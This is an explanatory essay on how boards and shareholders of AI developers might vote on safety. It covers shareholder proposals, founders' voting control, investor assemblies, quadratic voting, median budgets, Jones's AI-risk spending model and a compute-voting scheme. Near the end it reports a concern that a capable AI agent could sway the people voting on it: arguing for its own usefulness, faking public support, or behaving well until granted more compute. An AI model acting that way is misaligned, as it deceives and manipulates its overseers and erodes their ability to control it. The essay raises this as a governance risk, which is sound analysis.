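Anthropic's founders can outvote all its other shareholders, so a shareholder vote there would mainly show what the founders want. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have held many votes in recent years on AI proposals drafted by shareholders. The votes are not binding. How much weight a board should give them depends partly on whether it owes its shareholders anything besides money.

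### When shareholders should decide

In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a company should make as much money as it could within the law and ethical custom, and let its shareholders give to the causes they preferred. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that a company should serve its shareholders but think shareholders care about more than money. People who own shares also buy electric cars and fair trade coffee. Someone who would spend $100 to spare others $120 worth of pollution would presumably want a company she partly owns to do the same.

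Friedman's division of labour works for charity, because a dollar does as much good whether the company or the shareholder gives it. It fails when the same activity produces both the profit and the harm, and the company can prevent the harm more cheaply than shareholders could repair it. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings might achieve more if Walmart stopped selling the magazines than if they gave their share of the profits to gun control campaigns.

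One of the paper's numerical examples can be applied to an AI release. Suppose a developer would earn $150 million by releasing a model now, but criminals would use it to do $60 million of damage to small firms. Fixing the model first would prevent the damage but reduce the profit to $100 million, so shareholders would lose $50 million to save others $60 million. If the company released the model now, shareholders could give away the extra $50 million and still not cover the damage. But if they could undo the damage for $30 million, the company should release the model now, because shareholders could pay for the repair and keep $120 million instead of $100 million.

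Whether shareholders would vote for the fix depends on how much they care about other people's losses. A shareholder who counts a dollar of someone else's loss as 50 cents of her own would count the $60 million in damage as $30 million. That is less than the $50 million cost of the fix, so she would vote to release the model now. She would vote for the fix only if she counted each dollar as more than 83 cents. If the damage were $200 million, anything above 25 cents would be enough. Even a fairly selfish majority would therefore vote to prevent a harm that was large compared with the cost of avoiding it. But people often disagree about the size of the harm from AI, so two shareholders with the same ethics could vote differently.

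Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for their own decisions. An investor who votes to fix damage the company causes, and loses, may therefore keep her shares without valuing them any less. The share price then does not reflect her ethical preferences, so Hart and Zingales want boards to ask shareholders directly. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* explains why a vote is attractive. If shareholders care only about profit, they will reject any proposal that reduces it, and the company will pursue profit as Friedman wanted.

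Competition complicates the argument because a cautious company may lose its market without preventing any harm if a rival would sell an equally harmful product. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, but don't answer the question. AI developers face this question with almost every release, so shareholders voting on whether to delay a model would need information about what rivals were likely to do.

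### Four requests and the boards' replies

Shareholders have not yet voted directly on how long to test a model or how much to spend on safety. None of the 20 shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 concerned either question, and most of those on AI were requests for a report.

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to train and run its AI. The report would cover risks to the company's operations and finances and to "public welfare", what Alphabet did about them, and how it measured success. In Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the meeting, the board replied that the company already tracked the origin and use of data for all its AI systems and let publishers opt out of AI training. The proposal received 12.2% of the vote in June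 2026. The same request received about 12.3% a year earlier, when Alphabet also opposed it. There is no public sign that the company has agreed to produce the report.

Vancity Investment Management asked Alphabet's board to commission an outside assessment of what more the company could do about false information from its AI. The board pointed to its policies, its watermarking of AI-generated content and more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make its models misbehave. This response described Alphabet's work well but did not provide the outside view Vancity wanted of whether that work was enough. The proposal received 9.3% of the vote.

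A third proposal at the same meeting, from a Canadian church pension plan, would have made the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. The board preferred to keep its committees' duties broad, and only 3.7% voted in favor. In its reply to the proposal, Alphabet cited the Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025. Earlier that year, it had agreed to create such a committee to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust conduct. That settlement is a more likely reason for the new committee than the proposal, though *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results, suggests that the proposal led to it.

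Microsoft's shareholders gave stronger support to a proposal about misuse. Religious investors asked the company to report on how well it detects customers, such as armed forces, that use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war. More than 26% voted in favor in December 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The investors were dissatisfied with Microsoft's response and filed the proposal again, with the holdings behind it up from $80 million to more than $300 million. The board has recommended voting against it and the three other shareholder proposals at the meeting on 8 December 2026, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

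The most popular AI proposal at Amazon concerned energy. Shareholders at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta asked how each company would keep its climate commitments given AI's demand for electricity. All three boards replied that they already disclosed enough, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026). Support was 18.4% at Amazon, down from 20.1% in 2025, and about 7% at both Alphabet and Meta.

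Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, calculated that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026 (*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). The mix of proposals changed between 2025 and 2026, so the decline since 2025 doesn't show that investors have become less worried about AI. Support for the report on training data hardly moved at Alphabet and rose slightly at Meta, from 9.9% to 10.2%. The 2026 average includes a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon, which received 0.001%.

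### Support among shareholders who are not founders

Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote. Alphabet and Meta have a class of shares with ten votes each, held mostly by insiders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 53% of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg about 61% at Meta. Neither company publishes results by class of share, so outsiders have to estimate what the other shareholders wanted.

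Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on the training data proposal at Alphabet, including 1.51 billion in favor. Page and Brin held about 7.47 billion votes. If they cast them all against the proposal, as the board recommended, the other shareholders cast 4.90 billion votes, 31% of them in favor. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* excludes all ten-vote shares, including those held by others, and calculates 37.6% in favor. *Meta AGM Results*, a post by the blogger Mr. CorpGov, makes a similar calculation for Zuckerberg.

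| Proposal in 2026 | Support as counted | Estimated support without the founders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on AI training data | 12.2% | 31% |
| Alphabet: outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 23% |
| Alphabet: audit committee to oversee AI | 3.7% | 9% |
| Meta: report on AI training data | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 79% |
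| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85% |

The estimates for Alphabet count abstentions as votes against, as the company does, while those for Meta leave them out. All the estimates are upper limits, because the other shareholders' support was lower than the table shows if a founder voted for a proposal or did not vote.

Every AI proposal in the table would have failed even without the founders' votes, but those votes probably defeated the proposals for one vote per share. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes probably also defeated proposals for a yearly vote on executives' pay and for publishing results by class of share. Founders' votes also affect whether shareholders can raise a question again. Under federal rules, a company can refuse to hold another vote on a subject that shareholders have voted on twice in the past five years if the latest proposal received less than 15% of the vote. Alphabet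 could therefore refuse another vote on the training data proposal in 2027, although nearly a third of its other shareholders may have supported it.

### What a yes or a no reveals

Hart and Zingales imagined boards asking investors whether they would give up some of their returns to avoid a particular harm. The AI proposals specify no cost beyond "reasonable cost" and no particular harm to be avoided. Alphabet's shareholders could vote for the report on training data because they cared about people's privacy or because they feared expensive lawsuits. Both reasons lead to the same vote, so the board cannot tell from the result whether its shareholders would accept a loss for the public's sake.

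Votes against a proposal are just as ambiguous. An investor might be indifferent to the risk, trust the company's existing controls, or agree about the problem but dislike the remedy. Glass Lewis thinks support for having Alphabet's audit committee oversee AI may have been low partly because investors fear such committees already have too much to do. The proposer's reputation and arguments may matter too. In its supporting statement, the National Legal and Policy Center raised Alphabet's ties to American intelligence agencies, which an investor might have found irrelevant to training data. A yes-or-no vote cannot separate these reasons, but a board could ask its largest investors why they voted as they did.

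Companies also have a lot of control over what reaches the ballot. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, used to advise companies on whether they could leave a proposal out. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals, and SEC staff agreed on only five. The SEC declined to review such requests for the 2026 season. Amazon then tried to exclude seven proposals, and none went to a vote.

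In September 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins proposed that the agency stop overseeing shareholder proposals and leave them to the states. At the request of an activist from the National Legal and Policy Center, Microsoft agreed to keep the existing eligibility thresholds for proposals for a year (Reuters, *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026). If other companies do less, their boards will mainly face the shareholder questions they choose to allow.

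### Savers who can choose a voting policy

Many people invest in these companies through index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index, and the funds' managers vote on their behalf. In 2024 the three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about 29% of the votes at a typical S&P 500 company. Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) argue in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* that these investors never gave the managers authority to decide ethical questions for them.

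The managers often say that they only aim to maximise returns, but they disagree about what that requires. They voted the same way on only 31% of a hundred environmental and social proposals at the largest American companies between 2021 and 2023. Vanguard opposed 72% of the proposals, BlackRock 45% and State Street 28%. The result of a vote on an AI proposal may therefore depend on which managers a company's shareholders use.

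BlackRock began letting large institutions direct their own votes in 2021, and all three managers have since offered a similar choice to some individual savers. A saver picks one of a few ready-made policies, mostly from proxy advisers, or leaves the decision to the manager, but does not vote on each proposal. One adviser offers a policy based on Catholic teaching.

Institutions have used these programmes, but individuals mostly have not. Only 2% of the savers Vanguard offered a choice made one, and 40% of those chose to let Vanguard decide, so only about 1.2% moved their votes elsewhere. Hart and colleagues attribute this to rational apathy. A saver may own 500 companies through her fund and has almost no chance of changing any result, so she has little reason to study the options. Even if everyone took part, boards would learn little about savers' views on AI, because savers can choose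 only among policies that someone else has written. If a policy takes no position on delaying a dangerous model, a saver who chooses it cannot express one.

### Assemblies of randomly chosen investors

Hart and colleagues propose replacing the apathetic majority of investors with a small group that has time to think. A large index fund would choose 150 of its investors at random, pay them, and bring them together for two weekends each autumn. Investors who preferred to direct their own votes could opt out.

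The fund would choose the assembly's members by lottery, giving investors tickets in proportion to the money they had invested, but each member would have one vote. At the first weekend meeting, members would discuss past issues in groups of ten and choose at least two topics for the year. A committee of ten members would then select experts and written evidence. After a month with this material, the assembly would meet again and write guidelines for how the fund should vote. The fund could overrule the guidelines at first, but would have to explain why in detail.

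The majority view in a sample of 150 can differ from the majority view among all investors. If 49% of all investors supported a position, it would win a simple majority in the assembly more than a third of the time by luck. The proposal therefore requires 60% support, which reduces that chance to less than 1%. The higher threshold also means that positions with modest majority support will often fail.

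Hart and colleagues estimate the cost at $1.1 million a year. For Vanguard's S&P 500 funds, which hold $1.2 trillion, that is about one cent for every $10,000 invested. The legal position is less certain. American law requires workplace pension plans to act exclusively to provide benefits to their members. Some scholars conclude that plan managers may not sacrifice returns for ethical reasons, but Hart and colleagues dispute this reading.

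No American index fund is known to have held such an assembly. In the nearest precedent, a Dutch pension fund brought 55 randomly chosen members to Utrecht for three days in early 2024. They approved 49 proposals on responsible investment, which the fund's board was free to reject. This shows that ordinary savers will do the work of an assembly, but not that a company would change its conduct in response.

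### Expertise, rival holdings and people without shares

Shareholders know far less than management about what a model can do. Hart and colleagues argue that experts should supply the facts and investors should decide which trade-offs to make. For example, financial analysts can estimate the cost of treating farm animals better, and scientists can estimate how much the animals suffer, but neither can say how much money shareholders would give up to reduce that suffering.

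This reply is only partly convincing for AI. Experts disagree about whether a delay would make a model safer, and an assembly would have to decide which of them to believe. Much of the evidence is also confidential, and a company could hardly show unpublished test results to 150 investors weeks before a release. Hart and colleagues would make members disclose their trades and promise not to trade on inside information, but that does not protect trade secrets. An annual assembly would also meet too rarely to decide on particular releases, though it could write a general rule. Hart and colleagues suggest one for climate change, under which a fund would support cuts in emissions that cost up to $100 a ton. An assembly could similarly tell a fund to support outside testing of AI models unless the testing reduced a company's profits by more than a stated percentage.

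Another difficulty is that index investors also own the company's rivals. Suppose a delay costs Alphabet $1 billion, and $700 million of that goes to Microsoft and Meta. An investor who owns the same fraction of all three loses only her share of $300 million, so she may favor a delay that someone with shares only in Alphabet would oppose. Hart and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and want fund-level assemblies because a fund's investors also bear the harm that one company does to another. But owners of the whole industry also profit when its members compete less, and may support a joint slowdown because it raises prices. Alphabet's board would need to know which motive led investors to vote as they did.

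The hardest objection is that people who own no shares have no say. In the Hart–Zingales model, damage to outsiders counts only as much as shareholders care about it. The lottery has the same bias, because someone with $20,000 in the fund is twice as likely to be chosen as someone with $10,000, and someone with no savings cannot be chosen. According to the Wheeler Institute's *Democratising Corporate Governance*, critics asked whether adding up shareholders' preferences amounted to justice. The proposal's defenders accepted the limitation and said they wanted to improve shareholder democracy, not to settle what companies owe society.

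Investors are richer and older than voters in general, but Hart and colleagues argue that they resemble the public more than the specialists who now cast the funds' votes do. A company can also ask people without shares for their views directly. In October 2023, Meta held an online discussion with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, recruited to represent the public. They discussed and voted on the principles that generative AI should follow with its users. However, Meta chose the subject, and the participants had no power over its board.

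## Voting on a budget: quadratic voting in Colorado's legislature applied to safety spending

A yes-or-no vote on a shareholder proposal, like a ranking, doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. The economist Glen Weyl and others designed quadratic voting to measure this. Each voter gets the same budget of credits to spend across several issues, and casting v votes on one issue takes v squared credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. There is no public record of an AI developer's board using the method, but politicians in Colorado used it for several years to decide which bills to fund.

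### Forty-one lawmakers and 107 bills

In April 2019, Colorado's legislature had set aside about $40 million for more than 100 pending spending bills that would together have cost over $120 million. Chris Hansen, the Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, had tried a simpler vote the year before, in which each House Democrat could support 15 bills with one vote each. He told The Colorado Sun that it produced a "big blob" of bills with roughly equal support, as one might expect when a member's favorite bill and fifteenth choice each get one vote.

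In 2019 the 41 House Democrats had 100 credits each to divide among 107 bills, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*. A member could give one vote each to 100 bills, two votes each to 25 bills, or ten votes to a single bill. No member used all 100 credits on one bill, and many spread theirs thinly. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, and five of the top ten bills were about health care.

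Party leaders treated the result as advice. They funded some bills that had ranked low, including an overhaul of sales tax collection, and trimmed the cost of lower priorities so that the money covered more than 40 bills. Hansen said they would "undoubtedly" have funded many of these bills under any procedure. Democrats in the Senate, who worried about software faults, ranked their favorite bills instead. Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's counterpart there, thought this simpler method led to a similar outcome. The two chambers' lists don't show which method worked better, because House members mostly chose bills that had started in the House and may not have known the Senate's bills well.

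Two of the session's most important measures, on legalising sports betting and ending taxpayer refunds, also got few votes. Hansen believes members knew leaders would fund them anyway and saved their credits for bills in doubt. A low total could therefore mean that members thought a bill was unimportant or certain to be funded. A poll on an AI developer's safety spending could mislead its board in the same way. Basic security work might come last because everyone assumed management would pay for it. The board could reduce this problem by leaving anything it had already decided to fund out of the poll.

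House Democrats used quadratic voting again in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Senate Democrats joined them from 2021, and Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes the method, also helped state agencies use it from 2020. Working groups practised by voting on their favorite sports teams, then heard arguments for each proposal before they voted on their goals for the year. A task force of ten public and private agencies considered 19 proposals on behavioral health and found strong support for creating a new state agency, an idea the governor endorsed. In other cases the governor's office did not adopt the results, which disappointed some participants.

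The legislature's polls were anonymous and officially advisory, but they may have decided whether some bills passed. Hansen said in KUNC's *Secret survey results reveal top bills at state Capitol* (2023) that leaders generally scheduled higher-ranked bills earlier, which gave those bills a better chance of passing. Kerry Donovan, a Democratic senator, blamed the 2022 poll for the failure of her bill to expand wildfire investigations, which had passed the Senate unanimously. She also said in KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado’s statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022) that lobbyists knew when the poll took place and emailed members beforehand. Hansen defended anonymity because it let members express their real preferences without pressure from colleagues.

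In January 2024 a judge ordered the legislature to stop the secret polls. The Denver District Court's *Order Re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) found that they broke the state's open meetings law because voters could not learn what their representatives had supported. The judge called quadratic voting itself useful and lawful, provided it was transparent. That spring, Democrats replaced it with a survey in which members picked a limited number of top bills. The public could see each member's choices. Among the most expensive bills, five tied for first place in the Senate, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). Hansen had adopted quadratic voting to avoid such ties.

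Colorado's law does not bind a company's board, but a board would face the same conflict that was behind the case. Directors may answer more honestly in secret, while the trustees or shareholders who elect them need to know how they voted. A board could hold an anonymous poll before its discussion and then record each director's vote on the decision.

### What the credits measure

The votes show how strongly people care about an issue because each extra vote on it costs more than the last. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more, the third 5 more and the eighth 15 more. A sensible voter stops when the next vote costs more than it is worth to them. Someone who cares twice as much about one issue as about another will therefore buy about twice as many votes on it, if an extra vote is equally likely to change either result. If every vote cost one credit, the same person would do best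 to spend all their credits on the issue they care about more.

Experiments give some support to this theory. In a 2021 paper, *I Can Show What I Really Like*, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues had people recruited online state their preferences either by quadratic voting or on an ordinary rating scale. Quadratic votes more closely matched what participants did when money was involved, for example when they could donate to charities, as long as they had enough credits to vote with. However, the participants were strangers answering surveys, so they had no colleagues to vote strategically against.

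Some of the benefit may come from having a limited budget, with or without the quadratic rule. In a survey reported in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), people rated, out of ten, how well different voting methods let them express their preferences. Cumulative voting, in which people divide a fixed number of points without squaring, scored 7.63, against 6.06 for ranking. But when respondents had to choose between a demanding, accurate method and a simpler, less accurate one, they leaned toward the simpler one. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) noted that rigorous comparisons between quadratic voting and more established systems were still lacking.

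Even honest votes can't show whether one person cares more than another, and scores from 0 to 10 have the same limitation. If one director cares strongly about all ten items on a ballot and another cares only slightly about them, both would spread their credits evenly. Giving voters equal credits does stop the richest from dominating, as they could if votes cost money.

### A release vote in which strength counts

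Suppose a governing body has five members, each with 100 credits to spend on the year's decisions. One decision is whether to release a model now or delay it. Three members mildly prefer release and cast 3 votes each, using 9 credits apiece. Two are seriously worried and cast 8 votes each for delay, using 64 credits apiece. Delay wins by 16 votes to 9, although it would lose three to two if each member had one vote.

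Posner and Weyl (2015) had this kind of case in mind when they criticised majority rule in *Voting Squared* for giving too little weight to people with more at stake. The worried members used more of their credits to win, so they have less influence on later issues. Each has 36 credits left, enough for 6 votes on one later issue, while each of the others has 91, enough for 9.

The result depends on members having other decisions to save credits for. If the release were the only item, all five members would spend everything on it, and release would win by 30 votes to 20, the same proportions as in a headcount. But a list of the year's decisions can't include a danger that nobody has discovered yet. If a more dangerous model appeared in November, the two worried members could together cast 12 votes, while the other three could cast 27. Quadratic voting therefore suits a list of known spending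 priorities better than emergency decisions about safety.

The assumption that extra votes are equally likely to matter is also less plausible on a small board. If the three members who favor release learn that delay will get 16 votes, they can cast 6, 6 and 5 and win by one. If the other two foresee this and spend all their credits, they reach 20 votes, which the majority can beat by casting 7 votes each, using 49 credits each. Each side then chooses its votes by guessing what the other will do, and the totals become a poor measure of how much anyone cares. Predicting the totals was much harder in Colorado, where there were 41 voters and 107 bills.

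### Trading votes in a small group

Small groups also find it easier to collude. Suppose one director cares only about delaying a model and another only about a larger security budget, and each has 50 credits left. Acting alone, each can cast 7 votes on their own issue for 49 credits. If both directors instead cast 5 votes on each issue, each director spends 25 credits per issue, and each issue gets 10 votes.

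The deal works because squaring makes each extra vote by the same person take more credits than the last, so a group can cast the same number of votes for fewer credits by dividing them among its members. Ten allies who cast one vote each spend 10 credits in total, while a lone voter spends 100 for the same ten votes. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) explains that secret deals let voters obtain extra votes at a cost that rises in proportion to the number of votes, not to its square.

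A trade of this kind need not be corrupt, since two directors who support each other's priorities may reach a result that both prefer. But the totals would make it look as if both directors cared moderately about both issues, when each cared about only one. Members outside the deal would also lose influence without knowing why. A secret ballot makes such deals harder to enforce, because neither director can check that the other kept the promise. Colorado's judge did not have to weigh this argument for secrecy against accountability, because the lawmakers had defended secrecy as protection from pressure.

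### Choosing a percentage: the mean and the median

Quadratic voting can rank projects or choose between policies, but it is an awkward way to choose an amount. To decide what share of research compute should go to safety, a board can ask each stakeholder for a percentage. (Anthropic estimated its own share at about 6% for one week in July 2026.) Suppose five stakeholders answer 5%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The mean is 16.2%, and the median, or middle answer, is 10%.

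The mean uses all the information in the answers but rewards exaggeration. If the stakeholder who wants 40% says 100%, the mean rises to 28.2%, which is closer to what that stakeholder wants. If the other four respond by saying 0%, the mean falls to 20%, and from there nobody can improve their own result by changing their answer. The stakeholder who wanted 20% gets it by saying 0%. All five answers would then be false, and the budget would be twice the 10% that the median of honest answers would have given.

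With the median, no stakeholder gains by misstating what they want. The median stays at 10% when the last stakeholder says 100%, because that person's answer was already above it. They could move the median only by saying less than 10%, which would lower it. Someone who wants 5% likewise can't lower the median by saying 0%, and would raise it by saying 15%. The stakeholder who wants 10% already has that result.

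This holds only if each stakeholder has one ideal percentage and likes a budget less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The assumption seems natural for budgets, but it can fail when a project needs a minimum amount to work. Suppose the stakeholder who wants 20% has a research programme that needs all of it, and regards any smaller sum as wasted. That person likes 20% best, but prefers 6% to 10% because less is wasted. They can therefore gain by falsely answering 5%, which moves the median from 10% to 6%.

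A board can check for this by asking members to choose between pairs of budgets, neither of which is their ideal. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) reports an experiment that used such comparisons, with budgets that divided money among several issues. Comparing budgets takes more effort than naming a single figure, but it gives a board more detail about what members would accept.

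The median resists exaggeration, but it also limits the influence of extreme answers that are justified. It would stay at 10% if the two highest answers were 90% and 95%, even if the people who gave them had just discovered something alarming. A board that uses the median should therefore hear everyone's reasons before asking for numbers. It should also settle beforehand whose answers count, because adding two safety researchers who want 40% would raise the median from 10% to 20%. With an even number of stakeholders, it should decide in advance whether to take the lower or the upper of the two middle answers, because averaging them would give the people in the middle a reason to exaggerate.

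Medians are also awkward for dividing a budget among several purposes. Suppose three directors propose ways to divide the safety budget among alignment, security and preventing misuse. One proposes 50%, 40% and 10%, another 10%, 50% and 40%, and the third 40%, 10% and 50%. The median for each purpose is 40%, so the medians add up to 120%. The board could scale the figures down to fit, but that generally restores the incentive to exaggerate.

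### Why honest answers differ: Jones's model

Stakeholders who answer honestly may still disagree widely. Stanford economist Charles Jones shows how widely in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), using an economic model of a whole country. He assumes that AI may kill everyone at the end of a dangerous period, and that people can lower this risk by giving up some consumption during the period. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

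The calculation starts from the $10 million that US government agencies typically use as the value of one American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk in ten years' time, which spending could halve. A 40-year-old would by then have fewer years left to lose, so Jones reduces the value of a life to about 120 years of consumption. Halving the risk is therefore worth 120 × 1% × 0.5, or 60% of one year's income.

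How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones assumes that devoting a year's income to safety would remove half of the risk that spending can remove. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its income on AI safety every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time produces very different budgets.

| Change from the baseline | Kind of disagreement | Best yearly spending, % of national income |
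|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | Belief | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | Belief | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | Belief | 5.9 |
| Spending works less well (a year's income removes 20% of the removable risk) | Belief | 7.2 |
| Spending works better (a year's income removes 80%) | Belief | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | Value | 8.3 |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | Value | 29.5 |

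Sometimes the best budget is zero. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if the product of its effectiveness, the number of years and the value of removing the risk exceeds 1. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and the country should spend nothing. A director who votes for no safety budget might therefore value human life as much as the other directors do, but think the danger is very small or the research is useless.

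The table's main problem for a board is that different opinions can lead to the same number. A director who thinks the risk is 0.5% and one who puts half the usual value on a life would both ask for 8.3%. New evidence about the risk might change the first director's mind but should not change the second's valuation of a life. Beliefs about effectiveness are even harder to infer. A director who thinks safety research works unusually well wants less than the baseline because a smaller sum achieves most of the benefit, while one who thinks it works badly also wants less because the money achieves little.

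Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain assumptions at random from ranges centred on or near the baseline values. The resulting budgets averaged 8.1%, about half of what the baseline assumptions produce, and about a third of them were zero. A board could therefore get a much larger budget by averaging its members' beliefs and calculating a budget from those than by averaging the budgets they ask for. It should choose between these methods before anyone sees the numbers.

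A company can't use any of these percentages as its compute budget. Jones calculated them as shares of national income and counted the lives of everyone in the country, while most of the harm from a developer's mistake would fall on people outside the company. He mentions this gap as a reason to consider government policies such as a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Many people in the field also believe the risk is far higher than his baseline of 1%. In a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7%. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", which follows from most of his simulations but not from the one-third in which the best budget is zero.

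### When the order of votes decides the release

Single-peaked preferences are plausible for percentages because percentages lie on a line from low to high. Release plans may not have such an order. Suppose three directors rank full release, limited release and delay as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full release | Limited release | Delay |
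| B | Limited release | Delay | Full release |
| C | Delay | Full release | Limited release |

Three directors each hold a reasonable position on who should have access to a model. Director A thinks wide access does the most good. Director B fears misuse and would trust only selected customers with it. Director C thinks the model is not ready, but would rather let everyone examine it than give a few favored companies a private advantage.

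The majority's preferences nevertheless form a cycle. Directors A and C prefer full release to limited release, A and B prefer limited release to delay, and B and C prefer delay to full release. Whatever the board chooses, two of its three directors would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

Boards usually vote on one motion at a time, so the chair can exploit a cycle by choosing the order of the votes. If everyone votes honestly, a chair who wants full release can first ask the board to choose between limited release and delay. Limited release wins that vote, then loses to full release. A chair who wants delay can start with full against limited release, and one who wants limited release can start with delay against full release. In each case the option introduced last wins, and the minutes would record a majority for it.

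Directors who see the chair's plan can sometimes defeat it. Under the first of these orders, B can foresee that limited release would lose to full release, B's last choice. B can prevent this by voting for delay in the first round, because delay will then win that round and go on to beat full release. The chair therefore has to guess how strategically the others will vote. But a director who learns the order only at the meeting has little time to work this out, so controlling the agenda is still valuable.

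A cycle requires someone like C, who prefers both extremes to the option in the middle. If all three directors had single-peaked preferences on the line from full release to delay, one option would beat or tie every other. A board can check for a cycle by voting on all three pairs before it treats any result as final. If a cycle appears, majority rule has not produced an answer, and the directors need another rule, such as scores or quadratic votes. These rules always produce totals the board can rank, but they bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

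### Resourced Authority: voting under a safety ceiling

The rules above let voters choose any option on the ballot, including a dangerous one. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system in which voters decide whether an AI agent may run and how much compute it gets, but can't raise the safety limit. The paper presents a mathematical model and reports no trial of it.

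At the start of each period, stakeholders contribute credits either to authorise the agent or to halt it. The system takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares each side's total. Suppose five supporters contribute 4 credits each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters' roots add up to 10, for a score of 100, and the objector's root is 6, for a score of 36. The supporters win, although they contributed only 20 credits in total.

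The agent may start only if independent tests have certified it as safe to run, its supporters' score reaches a minimum, and their lead over the objectors is large enough. A bigger lead gives the agent more compute, up to a fixed ceiling. A signed licence sets how much of this compute the agent may use, and the chips stop when the allowance runs out. If the supporters fail, everyone gets their credits back. The company also posts a bond, which goes to objectors if an inquiry confirms that they were harmed.

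An agent needs a larger lead to start than to continue. Chandra and colleagues present this as a bias toward safety, because a narrow lead is not enough to start an agent. But it also lets a running agent continue with less support than it would need to start. A board more worried about agents already in use might require the same lead for both.

Resourced Authority uses square roots as quadratic voting does, where 4 credits buy 2 votes and 36 buy 6, but it gives strong preferences less weight. In theory, someone with nine times as much at stake casts about nine times as many votes under quadratic voting, but has only three times the influence under Resourced Authority, because people there contribute credits in proportion to their stakes. If the contributions in the example measure real gains and losses, the five supporters gain 20 in total, the objector loses 36, and the agent runs anyway.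 The design is meant to favor broad support so that a wealthy minority can't control the agent, but in a dispute about safety, the one objector may be the person who would be hurt.

The objector could also win by recruiting friends. If four people each contributed 9 of the 36 credits, the square roots of their contributions would add up to 12 and their score would be 144, beating the supporters' 100. The proposal assumes that some other system prevents collusion and false identities. Its main theorem also assumes that stakeholders know how much the decision matters to one another. That may be roughly true on a board, but people who know each other that well can also collude easily.

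Chandra and colleagues limit the proposal to agents that could do only reversible harm and whose stakeholders form a definite group, such as an agent that allocates electricity on a city's grid. They exclude general-purpose chatbots, weapons and anything that could cause a catastrophe, which must be governed by the safety limit rather than a vote. A laboratory could use a simplified version as an internal checkpoint for a risky agent. Its board would still have to decide who sets the safety limit and on what evidence, because those questions can't be settled with voting credits.

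The most serious problem, in Chandra and colleagues' view, is that a capable agent could influence the people who vote on it. It might argue for its own usefulness, create the appearance of public support, or behave well until it had earned more compute. They suggest basing the company's liability on verified outcomes instead of stakeholders' opinions, but acknowledge that this does not solve the problem. In a laboratory, the staff who worked with an agent every day would be among the best-informed voters, but the agent would also have the most opportunity to persuade them.

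## Expert panels and risk appetite: separating disputes about facts from disputes about values

In Jones's model, a low estimate of the danger can lead to the same safety budget as a low value on human life. Before a board combines its members' answers, it should find out whether they disagree about what will happen or about how much the outcomes matter.

A board can separate disputes about facts from disputes about values by asking two questions. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to delay a model. The chair first asks how likely the model is to cause a serious incident in its first year. Directors A and C answer 1%, and B answers 6%. The chair then asks how high a chance they would accept. A and B answer 2%, and C answers 0.5%. A therefore wants to release the model, while B and C want to delay it. A and B would agree if they had the same evidence, so the board should look for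 more evidence. A and C already agree about the evidence but disagree about how much risk to accept, which no expert can settle for them.

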